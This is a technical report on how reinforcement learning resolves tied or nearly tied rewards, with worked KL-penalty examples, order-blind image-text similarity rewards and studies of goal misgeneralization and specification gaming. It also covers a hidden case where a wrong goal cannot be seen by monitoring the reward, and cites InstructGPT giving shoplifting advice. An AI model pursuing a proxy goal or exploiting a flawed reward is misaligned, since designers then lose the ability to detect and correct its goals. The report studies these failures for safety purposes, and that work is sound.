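Training rarely starts from an agent with no habits. Many methods also deliberately keep the new policy close to a reference policy π_ref, often the one from which training started. They subtract a penalty, so that training maximizes

E[R(y)] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where y is an outcome, such as scene A or scene B. The KL divergence is the average of ln(π(y) / π_ref(y)) over the outcomes that π produces. It is zero if the two policies agree and grows as they move apart. The number β sets the strength of the penalty.

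The best policy for this objective has a simple form, which GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning Is Designed to Mode Collapse*, use to analyse the training of language models:

π*(y) is proportional to π_ref(y) · exp(R(y)/β).

Dividing this expression for scene A by the one for scene B gives

π*(A) / π*(B) = [π_ref(A) / π_ref(B)] · exp( (R(A) − R(B)) / β ).

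If the two scenes have the same reward, the exponential equals 1 and their odds stay the same as in the reference policy, however weak or strong the penalty is. Suppose the reference policy produces scene B in 45% of episodes, scene A in 5% and lower-scoring tables in the rest. With a small β, training almost eliminates the other tables, and the agent produces scene B in about 90% of episodes and scene A in about 10%. These 9 to 1 odds come from the reference policy, not the sentence, and might reflect demonstrations in which the ball was usually red.

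If an agent reads its instruction, its reference policy can give the scenes different odds for each sentence. If that policy already produces the right scene nine times out of ten for both sentences, a reward that scores the scenes equally leaves this correct behaviour in place. The agent then seems to have learned word order from the reward, although the reference policy already followed it.

Dymetman (2026) points out in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* that, without the penalty, infinitely many policies are optimal when several outcomes share the highest reward. An optimal policy can always produce the same one of these outcomes or mix them in any proportion. As β approaches zero, the optimal policy under the penalized objective approaches just one of them, the reference policy with the lower-scoring outcomes removed and the relative probabilities of the rest unchanged.

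Dymetman also explains why this rule can fail in practice. A network usually can't represent the ideal policy exactly, so training produces an imperfect one. In his example, three of five outcomes earn the reward, and preserving the prior odds would give them probabilities of 20%, 44% and 36%. One imperfect policy stays close to these odds but earns no reward in 7% of cases. Another puts 88% on a single outcome and earns no reward in only 2% of cases. His numbers imply that the lopsided policy scores better on the objective once β falls below about 0.06.

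GX-Chen and colleagues saw such a concentration in a real language model, Qwen2.5-3B. They asked it to pick 1 or 2 at random and gave a reward of 1 for either answer in the right format. In all but one of the runs with the ordinary penalty, the model ended up giving only one answer. In most of these runs it was 1, which had been more likely before training. The formula explains why training didn't favour the less likely answer. But a policy that preserves the prior odds can't drop an answer that was reasonably common at the start, so some of the concentration must come from the training process itself.

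### Chance and early success

In *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization*, Lochab, Li and Zhang (2026) trained a very small policy that chose among 20 outputs, three of which were correct and earned the same reward. They used GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), a common method for training language models that samples a group of attempts and makes those with above-average reward more likely. Even when the policy started out giving all 20 outputs equal probability, training settled on one of the correct outputs, and which one was arbitrary.

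A group of eight attempts might happen to include one correct output three times and another only once. Each success adds to the update, so the first output is reinforced three times as strongly and becomes more likely to appear in the next group. An output that becomes rare has little chance to recover. If its probability is 1%, it appears in only about 8% of groups of eight, and the successes of other outputs reduce its probability in the meantime.

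The same feedback exists without any sampling noise, as Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, show. They study a policy that chooses directly among outcomes and improves smoothly in the direction that raises its expected return. Let p_A and p_B be the probabilities of scenes A and B. The advantage of a scene is its reward minus the policy's current average reward. The odds then change at the rate

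d/dt ln(p_A / p_B) = p_A · (advantage of A) − p_B · (advantage of B).

If the two scenes earn the same reward, they have the same advantage, and the rate is (p_A − p_B) times that advantage. As long as some episodes still end in a worse scene, the advantage is positive and the more frequent scene's lead grows, because each scene's update is multiplied by its own probability.

Sinha and colleagues conclude that collapse onto one outcome is inevitable and that the odds grow exponentially. For exact ties this overstates the speed. The advantage shrinks as the agent stops failing, and the drift weakens with it. Suppose scenes A and B earn 1, everything else counts as a single failure that earns 0, and the agent starts with 30% A, 20% B and 50% failures. Their equations then give the following course:

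| Episodes that earn the reward | Scene A | Scene B | Odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 30% | 20% | 1.5 to 1 |
| 99% | 82% | 17% | 4.8 to 1 |
| 99.9% | 93% | 7% | 13 to 1 |
| 99.99% | 97% | 3% | 38 to 1 |

These values follow from the equations, which keep exp(−z_A) − exp(−z_B) constant. Here z_A and z_B are the adjustable numbers from which the policy computes the two probabilities. Each of the last two rows takes about ten times as much training as the row before it. The odds grow without limit, but more and more slowly. If every available outcome earned the same reward, the advantages would all be zero, and only sampling noise could change the odds.

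In experiments by Sinha and colleagues, agents still concentrated strongly on one of several equally rewarded goals. In one experiment, an agent on a grid could reach two endpoints with the same reward, one by 35 different paths and the other by 7. It found both early in training but soon went to the first almost 100% of the time. If all 42 paths had been equally likely, it would have reached the first endpoint five times as often as the second, so training greatly increased an advantage that came only from the layout of the grid. It did so even though the method included an entropy bonus, an extra reward for varied behaviour. In another grid, four symmetrical regions shared the highest reward, and the trained agent concentrated on one of them.

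Sinha and colleagues also trained a language model, Gemma-3 4B, on problems with several valid answers, each earning a reward of 1. Samples from the model trained with GRPO covered 16% of the valid answers when it proposed causal graphs, 32% when it reconstructed block structures and 10% when it wrote logical formulas. When they divided each reward by the frequency of the outcome, which removes the extra push for common outcomes, coverage rose to 44%, 90% and 61%, respectively.

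Such a correction helps someone who wants many different answers. It helps a designer who wants a red cube and a blue ball less, because an agent that produces scenes A and B equally often is still wrong half the time. She would at least see both scenes in her test runs.

These results don't automatically apply to a robot with a similarity reward. The analysis by Sinha and colleagues covers rewards given at the end of an episode, whereas a similarity reward arrives with every image. Many robot agents also learn from a critic, a second network that estimates future returns, and the correction by outcome frequency doesn't directly apply to them. But these agents also learn from situations they create, so early success can steer them towards one scene before they have much experience of the other.

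Older theory already left open how an agent chooses between equally good actions. *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2020) analyses this kind of learning without sampling noise. If several actions are optimal, its convergence argument covers only their total probability, not how that total is divided among them. *Understanding the Effect of Stochasticity in Policy Optimization* (2021) adds sampling and shows that early luck can lock in even a worse action. A method that commits too quickly to an action it keeps sampling has a positive probability of sampling that action forever.

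### When one scene scores slightly higher

Real scores are almost never exactly equal, and the formula for the penalized optimum shows how much a small difference matters. Suppose scene A is the intended one, the prior odds are 9 to 1 against it, its reward is 0.01 higher than scene B's, and β is 0.002. The odds of scene A are then multiplied by exp(0.01/0.002) = exp(5) ≈ 148. They become 148 to 9 in its favour, and its probability rises from 10% to about 94%. If scene B has the extra 0.01 instead, the probability of scene A falls to 0.07%.

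| β | Probability of A if A leads by 0.01 | Probability of A if B leads by 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10.9% | 9.1% |
| 0.01 | 23% | 3.9% |
| 0.005 | 45% | 1.5% |
| 0.002 | 94% | 0.07% |
| 0.001 | 99.96% | 0.0005% |

Under a strong penalty, the agent's preference depends mostly on the prior odds, but as the penalty weakens, it comes to depend almost entirely on which goal earns more reward. The change occurs where the reward gap equals β times the logarithm of the prior odds, which here is at β = 0.01 / ln 9 ≈ 0.0046. GX-Chen and colleagues used the same condition to predict that a trained policy would switch between two outcomes, with rewards of 0.75 and 1, at β ≈ 0.132. The preferred outcome did change between β = 0.15 and β = 0.10.

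Weak penalties are common, and GX-Chen and colleagues describe 0.001 as a typical value for β. At that setting, if two outcomes were equally likely at the start, a reward gap of 0.1 makes the better one more than 10⁴³ times as likely. In *All Work and No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*, Huang, Xu and Li (2026) prove that, for any probability below 1, the optimal policy puts at least that much on the best option once the ratio of reward gap to β is large enough. The result holds for both the KL penalty and the related Jensen–Shannon divergence. In the example with prior odds of 9 to 1 against scene A, the probability of scene A reaches 99% once its reward lead exceeds about 6.8 times β.

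The gap that matters is the difference in total return, so long episodes widen it further. If one scene scores 0.001 higher per image and the agent keeps it in view for ten images, the gap is 0.01. An accidental bias towards one scene could easily be this large, and the agent would then pursue that scene as firmly as if the designer had asked for it.

A small reward gap can also undo correct behaviour the agent had before training. Suppose an agent reads its instruction and produces the right scene 90% of the time for both sentences. Under text-side invariance, suppose scene A scores 0.01 higher for either sentence, with β = 0.002. At the penalized optimum, the agent is right 99.9% of the time on sentence a but only 6% of the time on sentence b. Its average success rate falls from 90% to 53%, while its average reward rises.

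These figures describe the best policy for the objective, but training may stop well short of it. The 2020 analysis gives an example with three actions, one of which starts with probability 0.94. If the best action starts at 0.05 and the remaining one at 0.01, the policy is close to optimal after 100 updates. If the best action starts at 0.01 and the remaining one at 0.05, the policy first moves towards a worse action and needs more than 7,000 updates to get away from it. The agent can therefore end up favouring a scene with a slightly lower score if that scene is more common at the start and training ends early. With more training, the higher-scoring scene can overtake it, as long as the agent still produces the higher-scoring scene from time to time.

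Strong optimization can also hide the scores' sensitivity to word order. In the earlier example with Δ = 0.003, scene B scored higher than scene A by 0.004 under sentence a and by 0.007 under sentence b. Suppose an agent that reads its instruction starts out equally likely to produce either scene and receives one score per episode. With β = 0.002, it produces scene A in 12% of episodes for sentence a and 3% for sentence b, so the words still affect its behaviour in the right direction. With stronger optimization (β = 0.0005), the figures are 0.03% and less than 0.0001%, so the agent produces scene B almost every time for both sentences.

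## When a hidden ambiguity becomes a wrong goal

If a right table and a wrong one earn the same reward, training doesn't push the agent towards the right one. If the agent can produce both during training, some tables will probably come out wrong then, and the designer can notice the problem. If it can produce only the right one, the reward and the behaviour both look fine until someone uses the agent elsewhere.

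### Two rewards and two training set-ups

Suppose again that the designer wants a red cube and a blue ball, and can choose between two rewards. The hand-written reward is 1 for a table with a red cube and a blue ball, and 0 for every other table. The order-blind reward is 1 for any table with one red and one blue object, and 0 otherwise, so it has both text-side and scene-side invariance for this pair of goals. These rewards are idealized, and the examples and numbers below are invented unless a source is named.

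She can also choose between two training set-ups. In the open set-up, the agent can paint either object in either colour. In the restricted set-up, the cube always stands on the left, the agent can't swap the objects, and the only paint available is red on the left and blue on the right. Each episode starts with two objects of the same colour. If both are blue, the agent can only paint the cube red. If both are red, it can only paint the ball blue. The agent can therefore reach the intended table but never the swapped one, which has a blue cube and a red ball.

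After training, the designer uses the agent on tables where the cube sometimes stands on the right and both colours are available everywhere. The two rewards and two set-ups combine as follows:

| | Open set-up | Restricted set-up |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-written reward | The wrong table costs reward in training | CoinRun case |
| Order-blind reward | Visible case | Hidden case |

In a case like CoinRun, the reward would distinguish the two goals, but only in scenes that don't appear in training. If the cube is always on the left during training, "make the cube red and the ball blue" and "make the left-hand object red and the right-hand object blue" call for the same actions in every episode, as reaching the coin and reaching the end of the level did in CoinRun. An agent that has learned the goal about left and right will produce the swapped table, with a blue cube and a red ball, when the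 cube is on the right.

In the visible case, the agent can produce both tables in training, and both earn a reward of 1. The tie-breakers from the previous section determine which one it makes. Suppose the agent makes the swapped table in 40% of episodes. Its reward is still the maximum, so a graph of the reward won't reveal the problem, but anyone who looks at a few finished tables will see it.

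In the hidden case, looking at the tables doesn't help either, because every finished table in training has a red cube and a blue ball and earns full reward. The first wrong table appears after training, when the cube stands on the right.

### Two definitions of goal misgeneralization

Langosco and colleagues define goal misgeneralization by two conditions in a new environment: the agent's reward is low, and its behaviour is still directed at some goal. To make the second condition precise, they compare two explanations of a recorded sequence of states and actions, τ. One treats τ as the work of an agent pursuing some reward function R, and the other treats it as the output of a device d, a fixed rule without a goal. Each explanation averages over many candidates, weighted by how plausible they are beforehand:

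p_agent(τ) = sum over R of p(τ | R) · η(R)

p_device(τ) = sum over d of p(τ | d) · η(d)

The behaviour counts as goal-directed if p_agent(τ) is larger than p_device(τ) on average.

Langosco and colleagues checked this on a small grid. They compared the agent and device explanations of each policy's behavior by negative log probability, which is lower for a better explanation. One policy kept walking to where the goal had been in training, even after the goal had moved. Its score was 14.1 for the agent and 30 for the device. Another policy got stuck when its starting point changed. Its score was 72 for the agent and 69 for the device, so the device was the slightly better explanation, and the failure was one of competence. They note that the calculation quickly becomes intractable in larger environments.

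*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) defines the term for any learning system, including ones trained without rewards. A model is capable of a task if it needs only a little further tuning to do the task well, compared with learning it from scratch. Its behaviour is consistent with a goal if the model can be viewed as doing the corresponding task well without further tuning. Goal misgeneralization occurs when the model is capable of the intended task in a new situation, but its behaviour there is consistent with a different goal and not with the intended one.

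The added condition about capability matters in the restricted set-up because the agent there has never used red paint on the right. Under Shah and colleagues' definition, one would first have to check that a little more training is enough to teach it to do so. If not, the wrong table would count as a failure of capability. Langosco and colleagues don't require this check.

### Misspecified reward or misgeneralized goal?

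Both definitions assume that the training reward expresses what the designer wants. Langosco and colleagues call the training reward the "intended objective", and Shah and colleagues take the intended goal from the function that scores the model in training. This assumption causes no problem in CoinRun, where the reward is correct. But if the reward ignores word order, one has to decide whether to compare the agent's behaviour with the reward or with what the designer wants.

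The visible case is a misspecified reward rather than goal misgeneralization. Shah and colleagues attribute specification gaming, in which a system exploits a flawed reward, to incorrect feedback, and goal misgeneralization to feedback that fits several goals. An order-blind reward does fit several goals, so one could argue for the second label. But in the visible case the agent also gets full reward when it actually produces a table with a blue cube and a red ball, which is incorrect feedback. The bad behaviour is also present in training, so there is no new situation to which a goal could have failed to generalize.

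The hidden case is harder to classify. It can be called misspecification because the reward function gives 1 to a table the designer doesn't want, and the trained agent's behaviour scores well on that function. Langosco and colleagues say in a footnote that unintended behaviour scores highly on the reward function under misspecification and poorly under goal misgeneralization. Shah and colleagues distinguish the objective the designers have in mind, the one they build into the system, and the one that best describes its behaviour. In the hidden case, the first two differ and the last two agree, which also suggests misspecification.

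The repair is different too. In the CoinRun case, the designer can add training tables with the cube on the right, and the agent will lose reward for making the swapped table. In the hidden case, the swapped table earns full reward, so adding these tables only turns the hidden case into the visible one.

On the other hand, the agent in the hidden case never received an incorrect reward. Only three tables can occur in the restricted set-up: both objects blue, both red, and the intended table. The hand-written and order-blind rewards are the same for all three. Training with either reward, using the same random numbers, would therefore produce identical networks, so it is hard to see how the flaw in the order-blind reward could have caused the agent's mistake.

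The online essay *Outer vs inner misalignment* takes this causal view. It notes that the agent isn't trained any further in the test environment, so its behaviour there depends on the rewards it received in training and on how the policy generalizes, not on what the reward function would return in the new environment. It therefore calls a failure outer if it was caused mainly by incorrect training rewards, and inner if it was caused mainly by inductive biases. An inductive bias is a tendency of a network and its learning algorithm to pick one solution over others that fit the training data equally well. By this standard, the hidden case falls in the same category as CoinRun.

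Another essay, *On the Confusion between Inner and Outer Misalignment*, recommends deciding in advance how to divide responsibility between the reward function and the training process. If the reward function has to be right for every table the agent may encounter, the hidden case is a fault in the reward function. If it has to be right only for the training tables, the fault is in the choice of those tables.

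Shah and colleagues ran into the same difficulty with a real system. InstructGPT, a language model that OpenAI trained on human ratings, gave detailed advice on shoplifting. They suggest that the model had seen few harmful questions in training and had learned to be informative in all cases, which would be goal misgeneralization. But OpenAI had told the raters to put helpfulness first, so the raters might have preferred the harmful answer. In that case, Shah and colleagues say, the example wouldn't count as goal misgeneralization.

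As this report uses the terms, reward misspecification and goal misgeneralization can both apply to the same case. A misspecified reward scores some outcomes differently from how the designer wants, and the order-blind reward does so whether or not those outcomes occur in training. The hidden case also meets the definition of goal misgeneralization given at the start. The agent's wrong goal has the same cause as in CoinRun, and the flaw in the reward makes that goal harder to detect and correct.

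### Rescoring the behaviour

The designer can tell the hidden case from the CoinRun case by recording what the agent does after training and scoring the recordings with the training reward. Suppose the agent has learned "red on the left, blue on the right" in the restricted set-up, and the cube now stands on the right. For the visible case, suppose the agent makes the swapped table here too.

| Case | Reward in training | Tables in training | Table after training | Rescored reward |
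|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoinRun | 1 | all correct | swapped | 0 |
| Visible | 1 | some swapped | swapped | 1 |
| Hidden | 1 | all correct | swapped | 1 |

The test shows whether the reward function can reveal that an agent has learned the wrong goal. In the hidden case it can't, so a designer who monitors the reward after training will see the same full reward as before. The test doesn't show how the agent acquired its goal, because the networks in the CoinRun and hidden cases can have identical weights and produce identical tables.

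A low rescored reward alone doesn't prove goal misgeneralization, because an agent that fumbles with the paint also scores poorly. To tell the two apart, one has to check whether the behaviour is directed at a goal, as Langosco and colleagues do, or watch the agent.

In one experiment described by Shah and colleagues, an agent had to visit coloured spheres in the right order and could observe its own past reward. In training, it could follow a partner that knew the order. When the researchers replaced this partner with one that visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent kept following it and collected more and more negative reward. An agent that used the reward signal properly could have noticed the mistake and started exploring. In the hidden case, the same signal would have indicated that nothing was wrong.

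With real similarity scores, the rescored reward will rarely match the training reward exactly. Suppose the intended table scores 0.31, the swapped table 0.30, and a table with a single colour 0.24. In the hidden case, the score then falls by 0.01 after training, compared with 0.07 if the agent had failed to produce two colours. Different lighting or a new camera angle could easily change the score by 0.01. If the swapped table happens to score 0.32, the score rises even though the behaviour is wrong.

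The exception is an order-blind reward that scores the intended table well above the swapped one. Such a reward is right for this designer by luck, and rescoring will reveal a wrong goal, as it does in the CoinRun case.

### A yellow line in a maze

The restricted set-up is invented, but several researchers have trained agents in environments where two features always coincide, then separated them. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line placed at random in a maze, then tested it in mazes with a yellow gem and a red line. The agent went for the gem in 89% of 102 trials, not counting mazes where it had to cross the red line to reach the gem. The reward had been correct throughout training, but every goal object had been both yellow and a line, so the agent couldn't learn from the reward which feature mattered.

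Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, found a more complicated explanation for this result than a natural preference for colour over shape. They first noticed a flaw in the original test: the agent saw a reduced version of each picture, in which the line disappeared about half of the time but the gem only about a fifth of the time. They redrew the objects, used small mazes without dead ends, and cut the training time from about 40 hours to 40 minutes on a graphics processor. This let them train more than 1,000 agents and test them in over 10 million episodes.

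In the first experiment, the researchers trained 100 agents to reach a yellow line, changing only the random seed, the number that determines a network's starting weights and the sequence of training mazes. Most agents strongly preferred a yellow gem to a red line, as in the original study, though several had no preference. When the researchers made the line green, many agents preferred the line, while others still chose the gem. The seed had changed the agents' goal, but most of them still found their way through the maze easily.

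Ramanauskas and Şimşek trace this to how the agent receives a picture, as three grids of numbers for red, green and blue light. A yellow object shows up in the red and green grids but not in the blue one. An agent can therefore learn to find a yellow line using either the red or the green grid, and it earns the same training reward either way. An agent that relies on the red grid can see a yellow gem but not a green line, while one that relies on the green grid can see both.

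To test this, they trained another 100 agents on plain black backgrounds and let them choose between a red and a green line. The agents split roughly evenly, and many had no strong preference. An agent's choice between the lines partly predicted whether it would choose a yellow gem over a red line, accounting for 56% of the variation between agents. One agent preferred the green line to the red line and the red line to the yellow gem, which suggests that it had learned something about shape after all.

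The researchers wanted to know whether the agents preferred colour or shape, but many agents seem to have learned a goal that was neither, such as "go to whatever is bright in the red grid". A designer who lists the proxy goals she can think of may miss the one her agent has learned. She may also miss a goal because it is rare. Of 512 agents trained to reach a white line, only one was highly capable and strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line. If one agent in 512 learns an unusual goal, a designer who trains and tests ten agents has about a 98% chance of missing it.

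Ramanauskas and Şimşek caution that their mazes may be too simple for agents to learn any meaningful general rule. They expect that more complex agents would show a real preference between colour and shape.

### Robots that hardly need the instruction

A newer study, *When Vision Overrides Language* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026), found a similar coincidence in much larger systems. It tested robot controllers that take camera images and a written instruction as input, and that had learned by imitating demonstrations, not from a reward. Each controller was run on LIBERO, a standard set of simulated manipulation tasks, once with the instruction and once without it. The last column gives the results without the instruction on the part of LIBERO where the scene stays the same and only the instruction determines the task.

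| Controller | Success with instruction | Success without | Without, same scene for all tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1% | 69.1% | 10.0% |
| π0.5 | 96.9% | 51.7% | 10.2% |
| π0 | 94.2% | 18.5% | 3.4% |

In the rest of LIBERO, the scene often reveals which task the demonstrations showed there. A controller can then do well by recognizing the scene, much as the agent in the restricted set-up can do well without distinguishing the cube from the left-hand object. This can't be detected from the high scores the controller gets when it is given the instruction.

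Fang and colleagues then gave the controllers new instructions that were feasible in the same scenes. OpenVLA-OFT carried out the new task in 0.4% of the trials and the old training task in 78.6%. For π0.5, the figures were 13.2% and 60.9%. Lack of skill explains only some of the failures. When the researchers removed the old task's object from one group of scenes, average success on the new instructions rose from 20% to 40%.

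The study is relevant to the other half of the hidden case, where a system may not learn to use the part of its input that is supposed to determine the task when the training scenes already determine it. These failures don't come from ignoring word order, since the new instructions often named different objects. The controllers also had no reward that could be order-blind.

Demonstrations that break the coincidence can help. Fang and colleagues trained π0.5 on a real robot arm with 20 demonstrations of each main task and none, one or two of each alternative. Across four alternative tasks, the robot succeeded in 3 of 40 trials with no demonstrations of the alternatives, 8 with one of each and 22 with two. These demonstrations showed the correct behaviour for each instruction, which is information that a reward that ignores word order lacks.

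### When separating scenes are rare

A separating scene is one in which the intended goal and the proxy goal lead to different outcomes. Adding such scenes to the training set is the obvious remedy for the CoinRun case, and a small share can be enough. Langosco and colleagues found that misgeneralization fell sharply when the coin was in a random place in just 2% of the training levels. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) analyses what happens when separating scenes are even rarer.

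They compare two aims for training. The usual one is to maximize the expected return, averaged over the training scenes. The alternative is based on regret, which is how far a policy π falls short of the best possible return in a scene θ:

G(π; θ) = max over π′ of V(π′; θ) − V(π; θ),

where V is the expected return. Minimax regret means choosing the policy whose largest regret is as small as possible. One can think of an adversary who sees the policy and picks the scenes in which it does worst compared with what was achievable.

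Training never finds the exact optimum, so both theorems concern policies that come within a tolerance ε of the best possible value of their aim. Returns are scaled to lie between 0 and 1.

By the first theorem, if separating scenes make up at most a share ε of training, some policy meets the expected-return standard and still pursues the proxy goal perfectly after training. One such policy pursues the proxy goal perfectly in every scene. In scenes that don't separate the goals, it is also optimal for the intended goal. In separating scenes it loses at most 1, and these make up at most a share ε of training, so its average loss there is at most ε. This proves that such a policy is acceptable, but not that training will find it.

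The second theorem guarantees that any policy within ε of the minimax-regret optimum will, after training, be within ε of the best return for the intended goal on any mix of the available scenes. In this setting the policy can tell which scene it is in, so some policy is optimal in every scene and has zero regret. A policy within ε of that optimum has a regret of at most ε in its worst scene, and therefore in any mix of scenes. If the policy can't see everything that matters about the scene, some regret may be unavoidable, and the guarantee weakens by that amount.

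Suppose the designer uses the hand-written reward, the agent can paint either object in either colour, and the cube stands on the right in 1% of the training tables. An agent with the proxy goal of painting the left object red and the right object blue earns 1 on 99% of the tables and 0 on the rest, so it averages 0.99, while the intended policy averages 1. If training stops within 0.01 of the optimum, it may produce either policy. If the cube stands on the right in 90% of the tables after training, the agent with the proxy goal gets 90% of them wrong.

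But the adversary would pick only tables with the cube on the right. An agent pursuing the proxy goal earns 0 there and one pursuing the intended goal earns 1, so the regret is 1, a hundred times the tolerance.

The same comparison works for an agent that makes the swapped table with probability x whenever the cube is on the right and is correct otherwise. Its average loss in training is 0.01x, while its largest regret is x. The highest error rate that each standard allows is therefore:

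| Tolerance ε | Expected return | Minimax regret |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 100% | 1% |
| 0.001 | 10% | 0.1% |
| 0.0001 | 1% | 0.01% |

If a share α of scenes are separating, the limit is ε/α for expected return, capped at 100%, and ε for minimax regret. Only the expected-return limit loosens as separating scenes become rarer.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues also trained agents in three kinds of maze. With ordinary training, the agents learned the proxy goal in two of them unless at least about 10% of the levels were separating. In the third, 1% was enough to prevent this. Training methods that seek out levels with high regret did better in most cases. In a maze where the cheese was usually in a corner, all of these methods kept agents from learning the proxy goal when 1% of the levels were separating. The most advanced method did so in all three environments with every nonzero share tested, down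 to 0.001%, but only when the researchers gave it the exact best return for each level. When it estimated that return from experience, it did worse than ordinary training in the most complex environment, where the agent collects keys to open chests.

### Regret computed from an order-blind reward

These guarantees assume that the reward is correct in the separating scenes, and an order-blind reward violates that assumption. Abdel Sadek and colleagues state the assumption and note that real reward functions may be misspecified in unusual scenes like these.

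Suppose the cube is on the right of the table, and the agent makes the cube blue and the ball red. This earns 1 under the order-blind reward, which is also the best possible return, so the regret is 0 and the adversary has no reason to choose this table over any other. Adding more tables of this kind doesn't help, because an agent pursuing either goal earns the same reward on all of them.

The same holds in general. Under text-side invariance, as derived earlier, every policy has the same return for sentence a ("a red cube and a blue ball") as for its swapped version, sentence b. Both terms in the definition of regret are then the same for the two sentences, so

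G(π; θ, a) = G(π; θ, b) for every policy π and every scene θ.

Minimizing the largest regret for sentence a selects the same policies as minimizing it for sentence b. The second theorem still holds, but it only guarantees that the agent will perform well under the reward it was given. If the reward depends only weakly on word order, the regrets for a and b differ slightly, so the adversary gets a weak signal.

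Regret-based training can make matters worse if the reward scores the wrong table higher. Suppose the swapped table scores 0.32 and the intended one 0.31, and that only 1% of the training tables allow the agent to make the swapped one. An agent that always makes the intended table then loses 0.01 per image on those tables and nothing on the others. This loss would barely affect ordinary training, but an adversary looking for regret would concentrate on those tables and push the agent towards the blue cube and the red ball. At least the wrong tables would then appear during training, where someone might see them.

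### Biases that favour the intended goal

Rewards that aren't order-blind have this kind of ambiguity too, because any finite set of training scenes fits countless goals, including "make the cube red until next March". Yet learning systems often generalize as people hope. When Shah and colleagues repeated the CoinRun experiment with the coin anywhere in the last 20% of the level, the agent learned to collect coins anywhere. "Collect coins near the end and ignore all others" would have fitted the training levels equally well, but the network's inductive biases favoured the simpler goal. Similarly, an agent in the restricted set-up might find it easier to learn "red cube" than "red on the left".

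This is a good reply in the hidden case. Every finished training table shows a red cube and a blue ball, so the tables provide the information that the sentence lacks. A designer who wanted the blue cube would have to build a different set-up, in which the agent could reach only that arrangement. A bias towards recognizing objects by shape could then lead to the right goal for both designers. The limit of one half derived earlier for the average success rate of agents that don't read the sentence doesn't apply here, because the two designers train on different scenes.

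In the visible case, the two designers share the same scenes, so the limit applies. The reply fails because any bias that helps one designer hurts the other.

Even when the ambiguity is hidden, it is risky to rely on a helpful bias without testing for it. Most of the agents that Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained chose the gem over a red line, but the agents disagreed when the line was green. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that their account doesn't predict whether training will yield the intended goal, only that both outcomes are possible. They also say that many of their examples were designed to show the failure, so they are little evidence of how common it is.

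The experiments in this section show that agents can learn a proxy goal from a correct reward, and that robots trained by imitation can rely on the scene more than on the instruction. None of the experiments combined an order-blind reward with training scenes that allow only the intended arrangement, so it is unknown how often an agent would go wrong under those conditions. The derivation does show that if the two tables scored the same, the mistake would not show up in the agent's reward.

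## Evidence from agents trained on similarity rewards

Several groups have trained agents on rewards from image-text models. The agents learned poses and simple object tasks, which a bag-of-words reward can express. They did badly in a game where the reward ignored the order of the steps. None of the results below compares agents trained on a goal with agents trained on its swapped version, so the central prediction is still untested.

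### Poses, objects and apps

In 2023, Rocamonde and colleagues used rewards from CLIP to train a humanoid to take eight poses, succeeding with five and failing with three. A reward that ignores word order could express all eight poses, so these results don't show whether CLIP used word order.

The paper's abstract mentions limited spatial reasoning among the causes of failure, but its discussion of the three poses gives more specific ones. Standing on one leg may be impossible in the simulator because the humanoid has round feet. Crossed arms and hands on hips look much like ordinary standing, and CLIP may not detect such small differences.

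The same group also trained an agent to balance a pole on a moving cart, with the goal "pole vertically upright on top of the cart". The relation is asymmetric, and swapping the nouns gives "cart on top of the pole", which roughly describes a pole that has fallen and swung below the cart. The agent succeeded in 100% of its attempts under most settings, but it trained only on the original sentence, so a reward that preferred an upright pole whatever the word order would have worked just as well.

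Rocamonde and colleagues trained agents to kneel using four versions of CLIP, an image-text model. Agents trained with the largest version always succeeded, and those trained with the other three never did. Yet the scores separated kneeling from other poses steadily better as the models grew, so a modest improvement in the scores can decide whether an agent learns the task. Making the simulator's textures more realistic raised success from 36% to 91%, and a better camera angle raised it to 100%. Neither result is evidence about word order, because the kneeling goal doesn't depend on it.

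In *Vision-Language Models as a Source of Rewards*, Baumli, Baveja and colleagues (2023) trained agents that were given their goals as text. In a simulated house, the agents had to find an object, lift one, or pick one up and place it near another. On an emulated Android phone, the agent had to open a particular app. As the agents earned more of the similarity reward, they also achieved more of their real goals. Rewards from larger image-text models produced better agents.

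Finding, lifting and opening each involve one object or app, so those goals have no version with the objects swapped. Two placing goals can use the same words in a different order, such as "place a cup near a book" and "place a book near a cup", but both lead to the same final picture because "near" is symmetric. The main results don't report such pairs separately.

The reward that Baumli and colleagues used would react to a swapped pair in an unusual way. It compares the goal sentence g with a list of other goals and computes

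p(s, g) = exp(R(s, g)/τ) / (the sum of exp(R(s, g′)/τ) over all goals g′ on the list, including g),

where R is the cosine and τ is a fixed number. The agent gets a reward of 1 if p exceeds a threshold, and 0 otherwise. Suppose the list contains the swapped version of g. Under text-side invariance, both sentences contribute the same term to the sum, so p can never exceed one half. With a threshold of one half or more, the agent would never earn a reward for either goal, which is at least easy to notice. With a lower threshold, or without the swapped goal on the list, it could earn the reward for the wrong table.

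### Instructions with the steps in the wrong order

*The Dark Side of Rich Rewards* (2024) is the work closest to this question. In it, Huang, Liu and colleagues trained agents to follow written instructions in three games. Crafter is a two-dimensional survival game in which the agent gathers food and builds tools. Montezuma's Revenge is an Atari game with ladders, keys and locked doors. In the Minigrid task, the agent walks through a grid of rooms and touches at least three objects in a given order.

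They tested two similarity rewards. Pixl2R compares the current instruction with the latest frame of the game, while ELLM- compares it with a stretch of the agent's recent history. Huang and colleagues first trained the underlying image-text models further on recordings of expert play. They then took matching pairs of recordings and instructions, changed one side, and checked whether the score fell:

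| Change | What it tests |
|---|---|
| Play the recording backwards | Order of events in the recording |
| Add "do not" to the instruction | Negation |
| Join two recordings and their two instructions, then remove half of one side | Credit for partial matches |
| Join them, then swap the two recordings | Order of events in the recording |
| Join them, then swap the two instructions | Order of steps in the text |

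The changed pairs still received high scores in all three games, even though the further training had included similar pairs as examples of mismatches.

Only the last test checks for something like text-side invariance. Adding "do not" changes the set of words, so even a bag-of-words reward could respond to it. Huang and colleagues' example of the problem, "take the red pill" and "take the blue pill", also involves different sets of words, so a reward that confuses these two instructions has a worse fault than ignoring word order.

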